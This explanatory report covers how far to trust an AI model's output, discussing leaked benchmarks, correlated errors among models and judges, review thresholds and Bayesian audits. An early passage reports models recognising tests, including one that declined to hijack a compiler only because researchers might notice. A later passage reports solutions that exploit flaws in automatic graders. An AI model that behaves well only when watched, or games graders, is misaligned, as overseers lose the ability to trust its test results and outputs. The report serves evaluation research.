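Leaked test questions have a similar effect. A model that met the questions and their answers during training can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. If a share *l* of the questions leaked, the model gets all of those right, and its accuracy on the rest is *a*, its score will be

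*l* + (1 − *l*)*a*.

With 60% of the questions leaked and a true accuracy of 70%, the score is 88%. A test of 1,000 questions would measure that score to within about two percentage points, and one of 10,000 to within 0.6, but the added precision would not bring the score any closer to 70%. A few dozen questions written after the model's training ended would better show whether it can solve new problems.

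A model can also distort a test by recognising it. In examples OpenAI has published, a model working on an impossible coding task wrote about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon suspects that it is in a test much more often than earlier Gemini models did. He finds mixed evidence on how much this affects the results. In one passage he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Argon behaved well, but its reason might not apply if it thought no researcher was watching.

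When a model passes a test that it recognises, the pass adds little evidence that the model is sound. Suppose a sound model passes 99% of tests, and an unsound one passes 70% of those it does not recognise. If the unsound model recognises most tests of a certain kind, it might pass 98% of them. Assuming the tests are independent, 100 passes of that kind multiply the odds that a model is sound by (0.99/0.98)^100, or about 2.8. Three passes on tests that the unsound model would not recognise raise the odds by about the same factor.

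Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to make it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. When faced with an open conflict between a user's wishes and a grader's, GPT-5.5 had treated the conflict as a test and submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer. Changing a model's beliefs through training documents avoids stating the conflict in the prompt, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested.

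## Disagreement with other models, measurements and people

A second source can give evidence about a single output, whereas a model's past errors and its training are evidence about many. The hospital could run another classifier on the same image, ask a radiologist or take a biopsy. A result that contradicts the model's label is rebutting evidence. Its value depends on how accurate the second source is and whether that source tends to fail on the same cases as the model.

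### Two classifiers

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of cases. If they share a weakness, both could be wrong on many more, say 4%.

| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 4% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 94% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 4% |
| They disagree | 9.5% | 2% |
| Chance that a shared answer is wrong | 0.3% | 4.1% |

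If the two classifiers' errors are independent, they are 19 times as likely to agree when the first is right as when it is wrong. With the shared weakness, this likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so agreement is almost no evidence that the first classifier is right. The pair with the shared weakness also agrees more often, so frequent agreement doesn't show that one classifier is a good check on the other.

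When the classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. Since their records are equal, each has a 50% chance of being right, down from 95%.

Agreement between two models is good evidence only if their errors are independent on the cases in question. Suppose the hospital's second classifier also learned only from images taken on the old scanners, and each classifier is wrong on 25% of images from the new one. If those errors were independent, a label they agreed on would be wrong 10% of the time. If both were wrong on the same 20% of images, a label they agreed on would be wrong 22% of the time, hardly better than one classifier alone.

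### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

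Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On the four-option questions, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on errors, while having the same developer added only 2.2. Using a checker from another company therefore removes only some of the overlap. Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to mark others, and each marker overrated models less accurate than itself because it counted their shared wrong answers as correct.

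The pattern persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested LLM judges, which are models that grade other models' outputs. Each judge picked the better of two responses, and its choice counted as right if it matched a reference answer. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91–93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Wrong reference answers could explain part of this, since good judges would all count as wrong on those pairs.

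Small open models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were much less correlated with those of leading judges, at about 0.07. The table applies the two-classifier arithmetic to a leading judge that is wrong on 8% of pairs.

| Second judge | Its error rate | Error correlation | First judge wrong when they agree | First judge wrong when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 50% |
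| A small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 6% | 13% |
| An imaginary independent equal | 8% | 0 | 0.8% | 50% |

Disagreement from another leading model raises the chance of error from 8% to 50%, while agreement lowers it only to 5%, about as much as agreement from the far weaker model does. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same asymmetry in a project that used LLMs to translate software. The team discovered the first wrong translation to slip through because a second model, which they had tried only to save money, disagreed about it.

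A different kind of model isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how LLMs and Jev, the model that did badly on computer logs, grade against written criteria. The LLMs repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

### Larger panels

Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry roughly as much statistical information as

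*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Hossain and colleagues found a ρ of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open models, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation no panel, however large, would be worth more than five. At 0.56 the limit is 1.8.

Even this can be too optimistic about unanimous answers, because correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong on 8 of 100 cases, and every pair is wrong together on 4. If those are the same 4 cases for every pair, all three models are wrong on those 4. If they are a different 4 cases for each pair, the three models are never all wrong together, but a majority is wrong on 12 cases.

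*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proved the general point and measured its effect. All 67 language models in the study, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to small open ones, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between each pair of language models predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3%.

When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

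Agreement between models is much stronger evidence that they are right when there are many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve each problem separately and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on none of 60 competition problems with whole-number answers, 0.4% of 500 other mathematics problems, and 14.3% of ten-option general-knowledge questions. Two models that make unrelated mistakes in a long calculation will rarely arrive at the same wrong number, but on a multiple-choice question they can easily pick the same plausible wrong option. When labels are yes-or-no, like the hospital's, two models that are both wrong always agree.

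### People as a second source

Models seem to share errors with each other somewhat more than with people. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe, to committees of three people and to two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The error correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between people and a model. Committees were right on 62.5% of questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. When only the committee or only Sonnet was right, it was the committee 45% of the time, so a user who saw them disagree had little basis for choosing between them.

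The committees were most useful when they had not seen the model's work. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided committees were right 36.7% of the time. Committees that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence, were right only 20.6% of the time. This supports having a radiologist read the image before seeing the label, although the comparison wasn't a randomised experiment.

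Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three LLMs, including the now old GPT-4o, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. A second opinion may therefore add more among people than among models. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that forecasting errors are also positively correlated between people and models, and that prompting the models to reason differently did not reliably remove the correlation.

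### Settling a disagreement with data

Two predictors with equally good records can give the same patient very different probabilities. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) proved that if this happens on many cases, we can use outcome data to find a describable group of those cases on which at least one predictor is wrong, and to improve that predictor. Their procedure requires choosing how large a gap counts as a disagreement (ε) and on what share of cases the predictors may disagree (α).

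1. Collect the cases on which the predictions differ by more than ε. Stop if they make up less than α of all cases.
2. Split them into those where the first predictor gives the higher probability and those where the second does.
3. In each group, compare each predictor's average probability with the share of cases in which the event really happened.
4. Find the predictor and group with the worst mismatch, counting larger groups for more, and shift that predictor's probabilities throughout the group by the size of the mismatch.
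5. Return to the first step.

The split stops differences in opposite directions from cancelling. Within a group, the same predictor is always higher by more than ε, so the two averages also differ by more than ε. The true share cannot be within ε/2 of both, so at least one predictor is measurably wrong on that group.

Suppose two models estimate the risk of disease for 10,000 patients. For 1,000 of them, the first model's estimates are much higher, averaging 60% against the second model's 30%, and 35% of these patients turn out to be ill. The first model is off by 25 points and the second by 5, so the procedure lowers the first model's estimates for this group by 25 points. This correction lowers the model's Brier score by the group's share of all patients times the square of the average error, here 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. Each round lowers the score by at least some minimum amount,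 and the score can't fall below zero, so the procedure must end.

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the reconciliation procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models that predicted outcomes such as income and reoffending. It never took more than seven rounds, although the theorem allowed for hundreds or thousands, and it nearly always removed the disagreement entirely.

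The result is of limited use to someone with one disputed output, because it requires outcomes from cases that neither predictor saw in training and corrects averages over a group, so it may leave a particular patient's risk uncertain. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more expert time on the few people about whom the predictors still disagree. They also stress that the procedure guarantees agreement but doesn't guarantee that the agreed predictions are true. If both of the hospital's classifiers make the same mistakes on the new scanner, they never disagree there, so the procedure can't correct those mistakes.

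### Measurement against prediction

A direct measurement is usually the strongest evidence to weigh against a model's output, because its errors tend to have different causes. For example, a new scanner may alter the images a model reads, but it doesn't affect a biopsy.

Biologists can make this comparison on a large scale with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates the structure's local accuracy, not the probability that it is right. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with structures from X-ray experiments. They measured errors in ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

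| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share of errors over 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Experimental structures vary too, since the same protein can take a slightly different shape in a different crystal. But the median difference between two such structures was only 0.3 Å, half the median error of AlphaFold's most confident predictions. So when a good crystal structure and a confident prediction differ by 2 Å, the prediction is more likely to be wrong about the protein in that crystal.

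As the table shows, AlphaFold's confidence is still informative. In newer tests on 530 proteins, *AlphaFold model quality self‐assessment improvement via deep graph learning* reports that this confidence was off by only about 5 points on average. Some of the large errors don't contradict the confidence scores, because every part of a protein can have the right local shape while one section sits in the wrong place.

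The score is much less useful for purposes it wasn't designed for. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) examined how well the newer AlphaFold 3 predicts the way a mutation deforms a protein. Keeping only structures with confidence of at least 90 did not improve the predictions. A researcher studying mutations should therefore not treat a score of 95 as a reason to dismiss a conflicting experiment.

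### When a measurement should yield

Measurements also have errors, and a user should compare their error rate with the model's on the same kind of case. Suppose a biopsy is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent of the classifier's. When the two disagree, the biopsy is right 94% of the time on the new scanner, where the classifier's accuracy is 75%, but only 20% of the time on the old scanners, where the classifier's accuracy is 99.5%. A doctor who always believed the biopsy would usually be wrong in disagreements on the old scanners, though repeating the biopsy would be wiser than ignoring it.

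Something similar happens with low-resolution protein structures. Researchers may trace a protein's chain correctly but place its amino acids one or more positions along the chain from where they belong. Sánchez Rodríguez, Simpkin and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep-learning predictions reveals a large number of register errors*, used AlphaFold 2 to look for these register errors in 16,662 published low-resolution structures and found possible errors in about one in six. For 403 of the suspected errors, a higher-resolution crystal structure of the same protein existed, and in 350 cases (87%) it did not contain the suspected error.

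That confirmation is only partly independent, because many of the sharper structures were in AlphaFold 2's training data. As a second check, the researchers changed the published structures as AlphaFold 2's predictions implied, and the fit to the original experimental data improved in about 80% of cases. In those cases, the prediction had exposed a mistake in how people interpreted the data.

The remaining cases show why people should check a model's objection before overriding a measurement. The human protein calcineurin can fold in two ways, and one published crystal contains both. The method flagged the unusual fold as an error, but the X-ray data clearly supported that fold, and the proposed correction fitted the data worse.

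## How far to discount a single output

A doctor may suspect, without being sure, that a classifier's known weakness affects the image on the screen. Suppose the classifier is less reliable on images from a new scanner, and the image file does not record which scanner took it. If half of that day's outputs at 99% confidence came from the new scanner, the doctor should trust a label at that confidence less than if the image were known to come from an old scanner, but more than if it were known to come from the new one.

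### Weighing two error rates

Let "fault" mean that the suspected systematic error applies to this case. A wrong label occurs either with the fault or without it, never both, so the two probabilities add up:

P(wrong) = P(wrong and fault) + P(wrong and no fault).

The probability of a wrong label together with the fault is the probability of the fault times the error rate when the fault is present. If *e*₁ is the error rate with the fault and *e*₀ the rate without it, then

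P(wrong) = P(fault) × *e*₁ + (1 − P(fault)) × *e*₀.

For the unidentified image, the chance of error is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 0.5%, or 12.75%, so the doctor should lower the 99% confidence to about 87%.

The right value for *e*₀ is 0.5%, the error rate on the old scanners. Using the classifier's overall 1% would count the new scanner's errors twice. P(fault) should also depend on the output and its confidence. If the new scanner took half of all images, but its images received 99% confidence half as often as those from the old scanners, P(fault) would be one third for an output at that confidence, and P(wrong) would be 8.7%.

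Almost all of the 12.75% comes from the possible fault. If the classifier never erred on images from the old scanners, the figure would still be 12.5%. A doctor who wants to trust this label more should therefore find out which scanner took the image.

Small doubts about the parts of an argument can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system was safe to release. That part had seven components, and 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each. The calculation assumes that every component must hold and that they fail independently. Separate arguments for the same conclusion might make 95% confidence easier to reach.

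### Tiny risks and fallible calculations

Suppose a model puts the risk that a dam will fail next year at one in a million. There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model is faulty, and if it is, the risk is 10%. The formula gives

0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. The model's own figure hardly matters, because the answer would be almost the same if the model had reported one in a billion.

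*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a scientific estimate of catastrophic risk gives the probability of disaster only if the calculation behind it is sound. In the paper's example, a report's estimate of a risk is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster. The overall risk is then just over one in a million.

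Ord and colleagues consider a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic. One study they cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examined a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The flaw had not hidden a danger, since the researchers' corrected estimate was below one in a trillion.

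Repeating a calculation doesn't help if the fault affects every repetition. Cryptographic software often tests whether a number is prime with a random procedure that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. After 64 runs, the chance of a false acceptance should be at most 2^−128. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) estimates a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that, over a month, a memory error makes the program accept every number. That is more than 2^80 times the 2^−128 bound. Extra runs reduce only *e*₀, so reducing P(fault) requires a different measure, such as memory that corrects its own errors.

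Gunn and colleagues also show that agreement can raise P(fault). In their model of police line-ups, 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% after ten. Witnesses make enough mistakes that ten in a row are unlikely to agree unless the line-up is biased.

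### Doubt about everything

One objection is that this argument would justify doubting everything, since any calculation could contain a mistake. We might even have to avoid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster. Not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel.

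The formula suggests a more general reply, that a possible fault matters only if *e*₁ differs from *e*₀. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers a lottery with a billion players. Bob's chance of winning stays at one in a billion even if the lottery may be rigged, because there is no more reason to think it rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The essay contrasts this with an election model that gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. If that model is flawed, the chance of losing returns to roughly 50%, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw would make it about 1 in 2,000 overall.

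The general possibility that a model is flawed has little effect on less extreme claims. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that some unsuspected flaw reduces the hospital's classifier to guessing. The chance of error at 99% confidence then rises from 1% to only 1.05%. The fact that any model can be wrong is thus a good reason to reject a reported risk of one in a billion, but substantially discounting a 99% confident label requires evidence about that kind of case, such as the new scanner's record.

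A better objection is that people often have to guess *e*₁. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if a collider's safety argument failed. For the dam, reducing *e*₁ from 10% to 0.1% lowers the answer from one in 10,000 to two in a million. The argument is therefore a better reason to doubt "one in a million" than to replace it with another precise figure.

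### When to check and when to override

To decide what to do about the unidentified image, the doctor also needs to know what mistakes and checks cost. Suppose acting on a wrong label costs 100 units, and a check that always gives the right answer costs 2. The doctor can also ignore the label and rely on symptoms and medical history. This fallback is wrong in 10% of such cases, and those mistakes cost 100 each too. The average costs are:

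- Following the model: 100 × P(wrong)
- Checking: 2
- Overriding the model with the fallback: 10

Checking a label leads to a smaller average loss than following the model when P(wrong) exceeds 2%. If no check is possible, overriding the model leads to a smaller average loss than following it when P(wrong) exceeds 10%. Acting on a label from an old scanner has an average loss of 0.5, so the doctor should act on it. Acting on the label for the unidentified image has an average loss of 12.75, so the doctor should check that label, or override it if no check is possible.

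These decisions don't require an exact P(fault). P(wrong) passes 2% when P(fault) is about 6%, and 10% when P(fault) is about 39%. A doctor who can only place P(fault) between 20% and 80% can therefore justify ordering a check but not overriding the label.

Real checks are imperfect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the condition for reviewing an output when some errors remain afterwards. If *c* is the cost of a review, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the chance that the output is still wrong after review, a review pays when

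P(wrong) > *r* + *c*/*L*.

If a radiologist's reading leaves 3% of labels wrong, the limit rises from 2% to 5%. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds that the limit should rise when reviewers are busy, because each check delays the cases waiting behind it.

A check is also wasted if its result would not change the decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this principle to medical tests. If the doctor would treat the patient whatever the radiologist found, the hospital should not ask the radiologist to check.

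### Changed stakes

The limit for checking is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a wrong output, and the limit for overriding is the fallback's average cost divided by the same amount. In the table, a check always costs 2 and the fallback's error rate is always 10%.

| Stakes | Cost of a wrong output | Cost of a wrong fallback | Check above | Override without a check above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
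| Original | 100 | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| All errors ten times as costly | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Only wrong outputs ten times as costly | 1,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 1% |
| All errors a tenth as costly | 10 | 10 | Never | 10% |

When every error does ten times as much harm, even labels from the old scanners are worth checking. The limit for overriding stays at 10%, because the fallback's mistakes also do more harm. It falls to 1% if only the model's mistakes become more harmful, for instance because a wrong "healthy" label sends an ill patient home while a wrong fallback usually means an unnecessary test. When errors do little harm, the fallback's mistakes do only 1 unit of harm on average, so a check with a burden of 2 units is never worthwhile.

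The chance of error that justifies reviewing a prediction can differ between labels from the same model. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River is warm enough to harm salmon. Their main scenario assigns a penalty of 100 to a missed warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the reviewer is always right, a "safe" prediction needs review when its chance of error exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when it exceeds 33.3%.

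A limit as low as 1% requires good estimates. Yu and colleagues estimated error risk from six kinds of signal, and their estimate ranked the classifier's errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did. But it sent 44% of days for review, compared with 31% for a simple rule based on confidence, and its average daily cost was 0.567, compared with 0.416 for the simple rule.

A blunt discount for unfamiliar conditions is to treat any input far from the training data as at least 50% likely to be misclassified. At ten other river stations, this rule sent every case for review. It was the cheapest policy at eight of them, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. A hospital without enough reviewers to check every unfamiliar image would also need to know which ones to check first.

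### Reversing a yes-or-no answer

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, reversing a yes-or-no answer helps only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be wrong, since the opposite answer is right only when the original is wrong.

Overriding an output can help even when its chance of error is only 10%, because the fallback uses other information. For the unidentified image, the classifier alone is wrong in 11.5% of cases and the doctor alone in 8.7%. If their errors are independent, the doctor's disagreement raises the classifier's chance of error from 11.5% to 57%.

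Unequal costs change how likely an error must be before it makes sense to act against an output. With Yu and colleagues' costs and no reviewer available, treating a "safe" river as too warm has the lower expected cost once the chance of error exceeds 3/103, or 2.9%. The river is still probably safe at that point, so treating it as too warm is a precaution.

### Erring on the side of checking

When P(wrong) is uncertain, a user who can check the output should generally err towards overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and needs five minutes on average to find an existing error. Each missed error leads to a loss of 600 minutes. If the true error rate is above about 8.5%, a worker who believes it is ten times lower wastes 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is ten times higher wastes only 7.

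Lijo also had an AI reviewer check short business briefs containing nine figures each. When he told it that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The experiment doesn't show how people would behave. The case for erring toward more checking also doesn't extend to overriding, because an unnecessary check only wastes time, while an unnecessary override can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

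### The optimizer's curse

An output can need a discount even when nobody suspects a particular fault. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option often comes first when its error happens to be upward. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is overestimate. With 30 such options, the expected overestimate is about 2.

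The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction showing that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the best option still ranks first 73% of the time. As the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses, the choice need not be bad, so the curse is a reason to discount the winner's score but not to pick a different option.

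Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what the user would have expected beforehand. If *s*² is the variance of the options' true values and *e*² the variance of the errors, the discounted estimate in a simple case is

average + (estimate − average) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²).

Suppose a model gives 30 candidate drugs scores that average 50, and the true values vary as much as the errors do. A chemist should then move each score halfway toward the average, reading a top score of 80 as 65.

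*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions. The system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Testing the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

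A model's confidence needs no further discount if it is calibrated for the selected outputs, but calibration over all past cases doesn't guarantee this. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a program that assigns refugees to the cities where a model predicts they will find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard evaluation method showed gains of around 60%. They also showed that false gains can arise even when the model is accurate and calibrated on past data and the evaluation uses a second model trained on separate data. This can happen because both models can be biased about the same rare assignments, and the program selects the assignments that look best.

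Selection can also make a known fault much more likely. Suppose an LLM writes many solutions to a problem and an automatic grader picks one with full marks. If 1% of the solutions exploit a flaw in the grader and always get full marks, and 1% of the others earn them honestly, about half of the solutions with full marks are exploits, so P(fault) rises from 1% for a random solution to about 50% for the selected one. As a remedy, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty from the scores of uncertain answers before choosing the highest.

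## How many failures are enough

The most direct way for a doctor to estimate how probable a suspected fault is is to audit some outputs and count the failures. Suppose the hospital has just installed the new scanner and has no record of how the classifier performs on its images. Another hospital with the same scanner reports a 25% error rate among outputs given 99% confidence, but it may have set the machine up badly. Our hospital gives the fault a 5% chance and, without the fault, expects the 0.5% error rate of its old scanners. Radiologists then establish the right answer for ten images from the new scanner that the classifier labeled with 99% confidence.

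### From counts to a probability

A failure is 50 times as likely with the fault as without it (25% divided by 0.5%), so each failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 50. A correct output multiplies them by 75% divided by 99.5%, or about 0.75. One failure therefore outweighs about 13 correct outputs.

The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. One failure and nine correct outputs multiply them by 50 × 0.754⁹, or about 3.9, which raises the probability of a fault to 17%. The last column of the table weights the two error rates by that probability, as in the discounting formula.

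| Failures in ten audited cases | Probability of a fault | Chance that an output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 5% | 1.7% |
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 17% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 93% | 23% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 25% |

Under the earlier limits of 2% for checking and 10% for overriding, the doctor would narrowly accept the labels before the audit. One failure is enough to justify checking them, and two to justify overriding them if no check is possible.

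These numbers apply if the hospital chose the ten cases at random. If it waited for doctors to report mistakes, it would count failures but not the correct cases that weigh against them, and it would miss failures that nobody noticed. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays an AI has called normal, because incident reports are probably insufficient. A hospital also needs to know when to start an audit. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic alerts at the Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 of its own radiology algorithms, including an alert for any scanner model that is new to the system.

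The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the two failures were images of the same patient, the hospital would effectively have nine cases with one failure, and the probability of a fault would be 22%, not 93%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for this by adding a second unknown, the probability that a program fails again right after a failure. If that probability is high even without the fault, a second failure in a row adds little evidence of the fault.

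### When a good record drowns the evidence

A user who treats the new scanner's images as ordinary cases will reach a very different answer from the same audit. The usual way to do this is with a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over all possible error rates. Beta(1, 99) has an average of 1%, the error rate that 99% confidence implies, and works as if the user had already seen one failure and 99 correct outputs on this scanner. After three failures in ten, the estimated error rate is

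(1 + 3) / (100 + 10) = 3.6%.

The user would check the outputs but would not override them, although three failures in ten are almost conclusive evidence in the table above.

The form of the Beta prior (what the user believes before the audit) matters more than its strength. A user who gives the fault only a 0.1% chance expects an error rate of just 0.52% before the audit, and so starts out more trusting than the Beta user. After three failures in ten, this user gives the fault a 95% chance and expects an error rate of 24%.

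The difference comes from how much probability each prior assigns to high error rates. Beta(1, 99) assigns a probability of about 4 in 10 trillion to an error rate of 25% or more, so under this prior three failures look like bad luck on a scanner that is slightly worse than average. The other prior includes a serious fault as a separate possibility, which three failures can make likely.

The two priors also respond differently to a longer record. A user who builds the Beta prior from 10,000 earlier outputs, 100 of them wrong, will estimate an error rate of only 1.03% after three failures in ten. The more good results the old scanners produce, the less the audit of the new one changes the estimate. With a separate fault hypothesis, those results only measure the error rate without the fault. A lower error rate on the old scanners then makes each failure on the new one stronger evidence of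 a fault. If the old scanners' error rate were 0.1%, one failure on the new scanner would multiply the odds of a fault by 250.

A user can reasonably treat a subgroup as ordinary when nothing suggests it should differ, as with images taken on a Tuesday. Even then, the user should assign some probability to an unknown fault, since no number of failures can raise a probability that starts at zero.

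The hospital need not know the size of the fault in advance. Suppose it keeps its 5% prior but thinks that if there is a fault, any error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. The probability of a fault is then 9% after one failure in ten, 82% after two and 99.7% after three. This assumption about the error rate changes the probability after one failure a good deal, but three failures are nearly conclusive with or without it.

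### Disagreement about the prior

People may reasonably disagree about whether 5% was the right starting point. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, warns that conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to the prior when testing may produce no failures at all. Its solution is conservative Bayesian inference, in which assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and then use the most pessimistic prior consistent with those beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) works out such worst cases for the probability that software will keep running without failure.

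If the hospital's staff can agree only that the prior probability of a fault is between 1% and 20%, one failure in ten puts the chance of a wrong output between 1.4% and 13%. That range could justify accepting the label, checking it or overriding it. The high end is reason enough to check a label, but not to override it. Two failures narrow the range to between 18% and 25%, which is above both limits, so the staff no longer need to settle their disagreement about the prior.

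### Testing after every case

The hospital doesn't have to fix the number of audited cases in advance. It can use Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed for quality control in manufacturing, which multiplies the likelihood ratios as the cases come in and stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. Limits of 95 and 0.05 keep false alarms to about 1% and missed faults to about 5%. The hospital would stop and conclude that the scanner has the fault after two failures in the first ten cases, or that it doesn't after 11 correct outputs in a row.

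Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision, but a hospital that uses a classifier for years will want to keep checking it. Ordinary significance tests are poorly suited to repeated checks. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who tests a model's calibration every day at the 5% level will almost certainly get a false alarm within a year, even if the model never changes.

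The product of likelihood ratios avoids this problem. If the scanner has no fault, the average factor by which one case multiplies the product is

0.005 × 50 + 0.995 × 0.754 = 1.

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 when there is no fault. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on a fault at odds that are fair if there isn't one. The gambler's running total is called a test martingale because, if there is no fault, its expected value after the next case equals its present value. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever turning $1 into $100 in a fair game is at most 1 in 100. The hospital can therefore check after every case, sound the alarm when the product reaches 100, and still have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

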